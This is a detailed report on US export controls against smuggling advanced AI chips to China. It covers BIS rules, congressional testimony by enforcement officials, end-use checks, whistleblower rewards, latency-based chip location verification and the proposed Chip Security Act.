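# US enforcement against AI chip smuggling and the February 2026 promise of tougher penalties

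## What the United States restricts and who enforces it

The United States requires companies to have a licence to sell its most capable artificial intelligence chips to China. Smugglers have built a trade in evading these restrictions since the first ones in October 2022. Stopping them is mainly the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the assistant secretary who runs the bureau's investigative arm, Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee that smugglers were moving advanced AI chips. He promised more cases and asked Congress for higher fines. Judging that promise requires some knowledge of what is illegal, which is not simple to state because BIS changed or restated its rules on AI chips in January, May and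 November of 2026.

### Chips and servers

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, which is most of the computation needed to train an AI model on data and to run it afterwards. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's supply. Data centres usually buy the chips in AI servers, rack-mounted computers that typically hold eight of them along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and that cost several hundred thousand dollars each. The export rules cover both the servers and the chips inside them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirm.

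BIS grades chips largely by "total processing performance" (TPP): trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 manages about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Nvidia's published specifications yield these figures for the chips that matter most here:

| Chip | Generation | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
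|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, cut down for the Chinese market | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | Hopper | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B200 | Blackwell, Hopper's successor | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to slip under the American thresholds of 2023. Washington began requiring licences for it anyway in April 2025.

### Rules about places and rules about buyers

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which goods need a licence, and for which destinations and buyers. BIS writes them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which also sets the maximum penalties and exempts BIS from the usual requirement to consult the public before a rule takes effect.

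An exporter starts by finding the item's classification number (3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers containing them). It then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS, which consults other departments before it decides. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. "Case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open, while a "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal. The EAR still apply after the goods leave America, both to re-exports between foreign countries and to transfers within one, so a Malaysian firm that sells a restricted server on to a Chinese one can break American law even if no American takes part in the sale.

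Export rules can restrict a destination, whoever the buyer is, or a buyer, wherever the goods are going. The best-known buyer rule is the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The headquarters test, a broader buyer rule, matters more for AI chips. BIS introduced it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and it took effect on 17 November 2023. It requires a licence for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the group of more than twenty countries under American arms embargoes. The group includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence for chips that a Singaporean bank could buy without one until November 2026.

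The headquarters test is harder to apply than a rule based on destination. An investigator can read a destination off a shipping document, but the headquarters test requires finding out who really owns the customer, and the customer may be lying.

BIS tried to deal with part of that problem in September 2025 by extending the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Within two months, during trade talks with Beijing, it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). BIS added 143 entries to the list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

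### Blackwell and the H200

The "ban" on selling Blackwell chips to China is, strictly, a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The rule does not set these limits by naming Blackwell, but Blackwell's data-centre chips are well above both.

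Case-by-case review comes with conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent barred organisations from using the chips over the internet, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment before export.

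The opening covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

Few H200s went to China under this policy in its first months. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the "very small quantity" he described covered both Hong Kong and the mainland. BIS had by then approved licences worth roughly $10 billion, according to an account of the hearing by Legis1 (2026), a congressional news service.

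By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and a few other Chinese firms expected similar deliveries, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American licence reportedly allows up to 100,000 chips, so each had received about a tenth of its limit.

Part of the delay came from China. Beijing also approves imports case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each firm's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. For most of the licensed chips, that means Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China,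 according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. BIS moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips to another section of the EAR, as part of the new worldwide requirement. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS under President Trump announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to the trade-law notice *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS did not repeal the rule for another eighteen months, and exporters had to work out whether the headquarters test had lapsed with the rest of the scheme.

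The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the test had applied since November 2023 and still did. According to BIS, the promise not to enforce had only ever covered sales to buyers without a parent in China or another D:5 country.

Two days earlier, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Bloomberg then reported that administration officials were arguing over whether their own policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg report, says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but May 2025 to May 2026 is about 12 months. A law-firm note, *BIS Confirms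 Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), says the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the guidance came just after the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had found that BIS never completed the notices to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required.

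BIS has the better case on the text, since the requirement never left the regulations. But it was part of a provision that BIS had publicly set aside, and a distributor's lawyer could have read the May 2025 announcement either way in good faith. Good faith is a weak defence against a fine, because BIS can penalise these sales under strict liability, without proof of intent, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. A criminal prosecutor has to prove that the seller broke the law wilfully, which is much harder after a year of official ambiguity.

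The guidance also says that, "until further notice", it does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already have. Baker McKenzie read this as a partial exemption from General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on knowingly dealing in illegally exported goods, and noted that BIS had not defined who counts as bona fide. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, pressed Kessler on whether Chinese companies could now keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

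The wording does not go quite that far, because it does not excuse the original sale, and an operator that helped smuggle its chips would struggle to qualify as bona fide. But an operator that can claim it did not know how its chips arrived has a fair argument for continuing to run them.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies at once while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. It finally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. (The text refers to "Super Intelligence" throughout, the administration's official term for AI.)

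Since November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as carrying a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule matters for enforcement because sellers who need a licence must apply to BIS before they ship. Previously, a seller could lawfully supply a Malaysian company with Blackwell servers without a licence as long as the company was not secretly Chinese, and BIS might hear of the sale only after something had gone wrong.

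The other main part concerns chips that never enter China. BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully train a model on Blackwell chips in someone else's data centre in Johor. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

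Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, counted across linked data centres. That is roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s, a small cluster for companies that train leading models. The control also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips. Operators already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which pick what shoppers and social media users see next, are exempt.

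Whether the control applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be anywhere. An early report, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), wrongly described the control as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

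### Diversion, and whose job it is to stop it

Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a place or user that its licence or sale did not allow, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. In outline, a company with a plausible name, in a country that can buy the chips, places an order and falsely states that it, or another acceptable firm, will be the end user. The servers go to that country, and someone then ships them on to China. Miller & Chevalier also found front companies, false end-user statements and ownership structures that hide the real recipient across recent BIS cases of many kinds. Every company in the chain except the last may look respectable, and the American seller may be deceived or complicit.

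Export Enforcement's agents investigate such chains. BIS can punish violations with civil penalties, which are fines it imposes without a criminal trial, up to a ceiling that Peters wants Congress to raise. It can also cut a company off from American exports. BIS cannot send anyone to prison, so for criminal cases it has to bring its evidence to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors file charges in federal court and can seek forfeiture, the surrender of goods or money involved in the crime. The FBI works with BIS on some of these investigations, and customs officers can inspect and hold cargo leaving the country.

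Sometimes both departments penalize a company, and sometimes only one does. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, settled with BIS and pleaded guilty to criminal charges, at a combined cost of $140 million, after selling to a Chinese military university that used an alias. BIS fined Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 after two of its German subsidiaries supplied Huawei without the necessary licences. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing Bosch's self-reporting.

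## What officials told Congress in February 2026

Peters was the only witness when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's South and Central Asia Subcommittee met on the afternoon of 24 February, according to the notice for *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). The night before, Reuters had reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, began with that report, according to the committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026).

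### David Peters

Peters was a prosecutor before he took the job. In *Prepared Statement of David Peters* (2025), for his nomination hearing that June, he told senators that he served eight years in the Marine Corps after law school and saw combat in Afghanistan. He then joined the Justice Department, first in the federal prosecutor's office for eastern Virginia and later in the section that handles fraud. He had prosecuted ECRA violations, as well as Mexican and Colombian drug-trafficking organisations.

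Democrats opposed him anyway. The Senate Banking Committee approved his nomination 13 to 11, along party lines, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, called him "woefully unprepared for this role", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025). The full Senate confirmed him and two other Commerce nominees in a single 51 to 47 vote, Manufacturing Dive reported. The International Trade Administration (2025), another part of the department, dates the confirmation of one of the other two to 7 October 2025. Peters had therefore been in office for twenty weeks at most when he testified, and some of the work he took credit for, such as the July settlement with Cadence, was done before he took office.

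Peters's earlier replies to written questions from Warren, in *Questions for Mr. David Peters* (2025), give context for what he said in February. He promised "vigorous and fair enforcement" and said he would consider the full range of penalties. But when Warren asked about safeguards on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, he answered that a different part of BIS, the Office of Export Administration, was responsible for writing rules. She also asked him to commit to reporting within 180 days on the tools and resources BIS needed to catch violators, and he replied that he would "welcome the opportunity to consult".

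### "Yes, there is chip smuggling"

Huizenga cited the DeepSeek report again when he asked Peters about chip smuggling into China. Peters answered, "yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," according to the Indian news agency IANS and Alexandra Alper of Reuters. Alper reported that he went on to say, "We are actively addressing this problem. It is among our top enforcement priorities."

IANS also quoted Peters calling the prevention of diversion "the priority for us in export enforcement" and "our bread and butter task". Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, in a letter the following month published by Cotton's office, quoted Peters as placing it among the top priorities, which is a weaker commitment.

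In his written testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), Peters had already told the subcommittee about indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over smuggled AI chips, so he could hardly have answered otherwise. His superior, Jeffrey Kessler, had conceded more. Cotton and Huizenga quoted Kessler as saying that BIS catches "significant smuggling" but worries that it is "just the tip of the iceberg". Peters confirmed in February that the trade existed, but his testimony contains no estimate of its size.

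Huizenga focused on how the government finds out about smuggling. He said the Chinese technology company Huawei had smuggled enough components from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2024 to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its best AI chips. By his account, Washington learned of this only because a technology blog discovered it and told BIS. He called it the worst export control violation in American history and complained that TSMC's penalty had still not been announced. He also promoted his Chip Security Act, which he said would keep AI chips from being smuggled to China.

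A widely circulated line from Peters's testimony is a misquotation. He wrote at the start that "the stakes of this mission have never been higher" and near the end that the risks to critical dual-use technologies "have never been more serious". An early IANS report combined the two, making him appear to warn that the risks to American technology had "never been higher". Lokmat Times' *US vows tougher export control enforcement* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026) both carried that version. IANS quoted the sentence about stakes correctly in its fuller report the next day.

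The difference matters little, because neither sentence is based on a measurement. Peters had told senators in June 2025 that export enforcement had "never been more important than it is at this moment", so the phrase seems to be habitual.

### Higher fines and more time

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, for a violation of ECRA. Peters testified that the law on arms exports, by comparison, allows about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction. He wrote that ECRA's penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors".

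The comparison has limited relevance to AI chips. Twice the price of a single AI server is normally more than $374,000, so the multiple, not the fixed sum, sets the maximum penalty for a shipment of any size.

Peters did not propose a new multiple in writing. He offered only to work with the committee on "the right level". Keith Self, a Texas Republican, drew a number out of him. Self had introduced a bill in November 2025 that would raise the limit to four times the value of the transaction or $1.2 million, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). (Self's office gives the present fixed sum as $300,000, which is the figure in the 2018 Act before adjustment for inflation.)

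At the hearing, Self questioned whether current fines deter violations. Peters called higher penalties "really key", IANS reported, and suggested a starting point of "four times the value of the unlawful transaction", or something "dramatically higher". Peters most likely meant that the new maximum fine should be at least four times the value, rather than that every fine should start there, because ECRA sets only a maximum and Self's bill would change only that.

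He also warned against discouraging voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation and usually pays a lower penalty. BIS learns of some violations only this way. A company that discovers an illegal sale in its records has to weigh a certain, reduced fine against the chance that nobody ever finds out. If even the reduced fine looks ruinous, its lawyers may advise it to stay silent. The worry is about otherwise law-abiding manufacturers and distributors, since smugglers who set up front companies would not report themselves anyway.

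Peters also encouraged Congress to extend the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a case, from five years to ten, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). This request got less attention than his first. The limit for most sanctions violations had already gone up to ten years in April 2024. The extra time could help in smuggling cases, where investigators may have to trace servers through several companies and countries before they can show who knew what.

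### Eleven officers abroad

The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, was more concerned with whether BIS could catch violators. She said in her opening remarks that the bureau had only 11 export control officers (Office of Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). These officers are posted abroad to carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is in the right place and with the right user. The 11 officers cover the whole world and every kind of dual-use good.

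Peters had written that "our resources are spread thin", and he told the subcommittee that new funding would bring "more agents, more analysts, more overseas export control officers". Congress had just raised the bureau's budget by 23 per cent, though the administration had asked for 77 per cent. Kamlager-Dove wanted BIS to spend the money on export control officers first, and she had a bill to increase their number. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill on 22 April, when BIS still had 11 of these officers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove (2026).

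Members also asked about end-use checks in China, which American officials can make only with the Chinese government's cooperation. If Beijing takes a year to arrange a visit, whoever holds the goods has that long to move them. IANS reported that Peters had "not yet seen evidence" of China holding up requests for long, though he agreed that a year's delay did not seem reasonable. His answer does not establish that the checks happen on time.

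Kamlager-Dove also complained that the administration had been dismantling the outside help that a small bureau needs. She said BIS had gutted the office that coordinates with foreign governments and had stopped training other countries to identify and prosecute diversion. She said it had also ended its regular training sessions for domestic industry and cancelled an annual conference that taught more than a thousand companies how to comply.

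She is a partisan critic, but her claims are specific and hard to reconcile with Peters's testimony. He listed "international partnerships" among his priorities and said that added resources would allow "more outreach to the business community". If she was right, BIS would have to rebuild some of what it had cut before it could offer more than it used to.

She also alleged that the chairman of G42, a company that was getting American AI chips, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in President Trump's cryptocurrency company. She asked whether anyone could be sure that Trump would stay out of an enforcement action against a business partner.

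### The H200 answer

Kamlager-Dove asked how many H200s had been approved for sale since Trump decided to allow them into China. Alper quotes Peters as answering, "My understanding is that none so far". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*, quoting Bloomberg, has nearly the same wording, while The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026) quotes him as saying that none "have been sold".

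BIS can approve a sale months before any chips move, so the wording matters a little. Tom's Hardware took Peters to mean that the department had approved no sales, while Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) emphasized sales. On either reading, no H200 had lawfully been sold to China by late February.

The same confusion came up again in April, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a Senate subcommittee that no H200s had been exported to China. Senator Chris Coons then wrote to him asking whether any had been licensed or shipped (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026).

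Peters had reason to say "my understanding", since licences are not his responsibility, but the answer does affect his work. While there were no lawful sales, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence of a violation at some point in its supply. Once licensed chips began to arrive, investigators would need to establish whether a given H200 was one of them.

### What Peters promised

Of the things Peters promised, he has the most control over the number of new cases. His agents open the investigations, though criminal charges depend on the Justice Department. Staffing depends on both Peters and Congress, because he can hire only as many people as Congress pays for. The higher maximum fine and the longer time limit are requests, because both limits are set by law and only Congress can change them. If Congress does nothing, Peters will not have broken his promise.

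He told the subcommittee to expect "more criminal and civil enforcement" in the year ahead "along these lines". The three civil penalties he had just listed were against Cadence, the chip-factory builder Exyte and Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. None was for smuggling AI chips, and the AI chip cases he cited were all criminal. BIS could therefore impose more civil penalties of the same kind without fining anyone over an AI chip, so any count of new penalties should list AI chip cases separately.

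Peters attached no numbers to his promises, and the only deadline was "the year ahead", which runs to about February 2027. Between his testimony and his answers, he committed Export Enforcement to:

- more criminal and civil cases than in the previous year, with chip smuggling among the top priorities
- more agents and analysts
- more export control officers abroad than the 11 it had in February 2026
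- closer monitoring of licensed goods after they leave the United States
- more outreach to companies and more work with foreign partners

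## Detecting chips that have been diverted

Peters's agents learn of diversions mostly from people, such as a seller who grows suspicious of a customer, an officer who visits a data centre and cannot find the servers, or an employee who reports an employer. Software can now provide some evidence too, by estimating where chips are. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some kind of check on every advanced AI chip that leaves the country.

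### The seller's checks

Sellers deal with buyers before officials do, so BIS publishes lists of warning signs, which it calls red flags. The general list, which is part of the EAR, includes buyers who won't say what the goods are for, offer cash for something that customers normally finance, decline installation and maintenance, or give a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. On 13 May 2025 BIS issued separate guidance on AI chips. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists this guidance among the year's measures. The guidance warns sellers about customers who had not bought such chips before the controls began in October 2022, and about data centres that cannot show they have the power, cooling and floor space for the chips they are ordering.

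A seller can check whether a buyer has enough power to run the servers it orders. An eight-chip Blackwell server can draw about 14 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need about 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. A company that rents a few rooms in an office block does not have that much power, and the seller can ask to see its electricity contract.

BIS may treat a seller who ignores a red flag as having known what it pointed to. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. So a seller who sees a red flag has to ask questions and, if the answers don't settle the matter, hold the sale or go to BIS. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without proving knowledge, but some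 other violations require it, such as selling goods knowing that the buyer will pass them on illegally.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used a narrower word when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. That could be entirely true and still not answer the legal question, because a company can sincerely trust a customer whose warning signs it chose not to look into. (Nothing in the statement shows that Nvidia did this.)

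*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information about "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. According to the report, Nvidia now wants lists of their customers, and of how much capacity each needs, before it allocates chips to them. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia will learn something about the renters as well as the buyer, though only what the buyer tells it.

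These checks work best on careless or hurried buyers. A front company with a website, a plausible order and a real lease may raise no red flags. The chip designer often never deals with the final customer, because the chips pass through server makers and distributors. The seller also loses money whenever it refuses an order. When the checks fail, the seller may be among the last to find out. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer now under American investigation, was diverting chips, and that he had seen "recent media reports" raising further questions about the company.

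### End-use checks

In an end-use check, a US official visits the buyer in person. BIS can order one before it decides on a licence, to find out whether the buyer exists and does the business it claims to do. More often, its analysts pick a past shipment and ask an export control officer to visit the address on the paperwork. The officer checks whether the named company is there, compares the equipment with the shipping records, and asks what it is for.

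In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before licensing and 1,786 after shipment. Export control officers did about 88 per cent of them, or roughly 1,620. If there were 11 officers throughout the year, as there were in February 2026, each averaged about 147 checks, or three a week, some of them in another country from the one where the officer was based.

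Nobody has published an official count of foreign data centres that hold restricted American chips, so this estimate assumes 500. At the present pace of about 147 visits per officer per year, visiting each site once a year would take 3.4 officers who did nothing else. Visiting each every three months would take nearly 14 officers and 2,000 visits a year, more than BIS made worldwide for all goods. Hiring more officers, as Kamlager-Dove demands, is therefore one of the cheaper ways to increase detection, but even doubling their number would leave most sites with an occasional visit at best.

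BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and made roughly one check for every 17. Even that ratio overstates how well the checks covered AI chips, because many sales to Southeast Asia needed no application before November 2026.

American officials have no right to enter premises abroad, and in China the commerce ministry has to agree to each visit and its officials come along. BIS's only means of pressure is a policy it announced in October 2022. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, which makes buying American goods slower and harder, and after another 60 days it can put the company on the Entity List.

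For smuggled AI chips, though, Chinese consent matters less than the questions at Peters's hearing implied. Officers visit the declared address, and smugglers don't declare one in China. A visit could expose the scheme in Malaysia or Singapore, where the servers are supposed to be. Chinese consent matters much more for the H200s that BIS has licensed, because their declared addresses are in China.

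A check also establishes only where equipment was on the day of the visit. If the officer finds it missing, BIS may learn who signed for the delivery, but not where the goods went. In its annual enforcement summary, BIS reports that it made 1,840 checks but not how many found a problem.

### Tips and rewards

BIS takes tips through its website and a telephone hotline. Informants can reveal things that a site visit or a form cannot, above all that a seller knew what was happening. A warehouse worker may have seen the labels change, and a salesman may have read the emails. But BIS cannot control whether anyone comes forward, and if it receives few tips, it cannot tell whether smuggling is rare or people are not reporting it. Informants also risk their jobs, and those in China or Southeast Asia may risk more.

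In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. It would pay an informant 10 to 30 per cent of what BIS collects when a tip leads to a penalty of more than $1 million. Congress has already created a similar scheme at the Treasury for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations.

The reward is a share of the fine, so the higher maximum fine that Peters asked for would raise the reward too. A front company that couldn't pay its fine would generate no reward, so the scheme would do most to expose server makers, distributors and other solvent firms that ignored smuggling. The bill was not one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach to the annual defence bill.

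### Location verification

The fourth method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre signals manage about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is close. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number.
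2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number shows that the answer is new.
3. The server records the time between sending and receiving.
4. It halves that time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after contacting it, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. That area includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur but no part of China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable.

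If the answer instead takes 30 milliseconds, the circle grows to 3,000 kilometres and includes both Malaysia and much of southern China. The result is inconclusive, because the chip may be where it should be but behind a slow connection. Measurements from several servers help, since the chip has to be inside every circle. But the method is much better at confirming that a chip is near a trusted server than at proving that it is in Shenzhen, and it needs servers reasonably close to the places where chips are allowed to be.

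Interference is of limited use to a smuggler. An attacker can add delay but cannot remove it, and added delay makes the circle of possible locations larger and more suspicious, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The commentary also reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, and that it can identify the country a chip is in without hardware changes.

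With reply times, the checker does the measuring. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it, so the checker has to trust the report. GPS receivers also need a view of the sky, which a server in a steel rack rarely has, and AI chips do not contain them.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from Tech Times. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not parts of Singapore from Johor across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour, even though a licence may name a particular building. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so it does not help enforce the November rule on remote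 access. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that an opponent with enough money and skill might fake a chip's location, which is a reason to combine location verification with inspections.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has free software that does some of this, now called Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025, Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) described it as a service that data-centre customers could use to track their chips, with no "kill switch" to disable them remotely. The software estimates location from the communication delay and from data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers also get a map of their chips, warnings about failing hardware and a cryptographic check that nobody has tampered with the system,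 according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

Nvidia's monitoring programme was optional for customers at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 the company made joining it a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in the region. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also promised to keep sending its own staff to customers' sites.

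Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about the number of H200s that ByteDance's American licence alone reportedly allows. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, no list of the chips it covers and no penalty for an operator that declines. The software relies on signed self-reporting that works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, and not on the H200 or the rest of the Hopper generation.

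Fleet Intelligence should be most useful when a known operator running the software loses a batch of servers. BIS would then have a list of the missing chips and the date they disappeared, whereas an end-use check might come a year later. But a chip that stops reporting may be broken, unplugged or on its way to a repair shop, so someone still has to go and look. The software also can't track chips that smugglers have already delivered to people who never installed it.

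In May, Dorsey had described Huang as denying that there was any evidence of companies getting round the controls. But on 3 December Huang told the committee's chairman that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In the written statement, Huang added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

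### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make such checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025, and by the end of February 2026 it had ten cosponsors, six Republicans and four Democrats, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The bill would give Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

The House text changed a good deal on the way. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from July 2025, already stretched the 180 days to a year. The fullest later text is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the congressman offered as an addition to the House defence bill in late June. It would set these deadlines, with dates here that assume the president signs on 31 December 2026:

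| Time after enactment | What Commerce must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules | 27 September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips | 31 December 2027 |
| 2 years | Assess whether the mechanisms need strengthening | 31 December 2028 |

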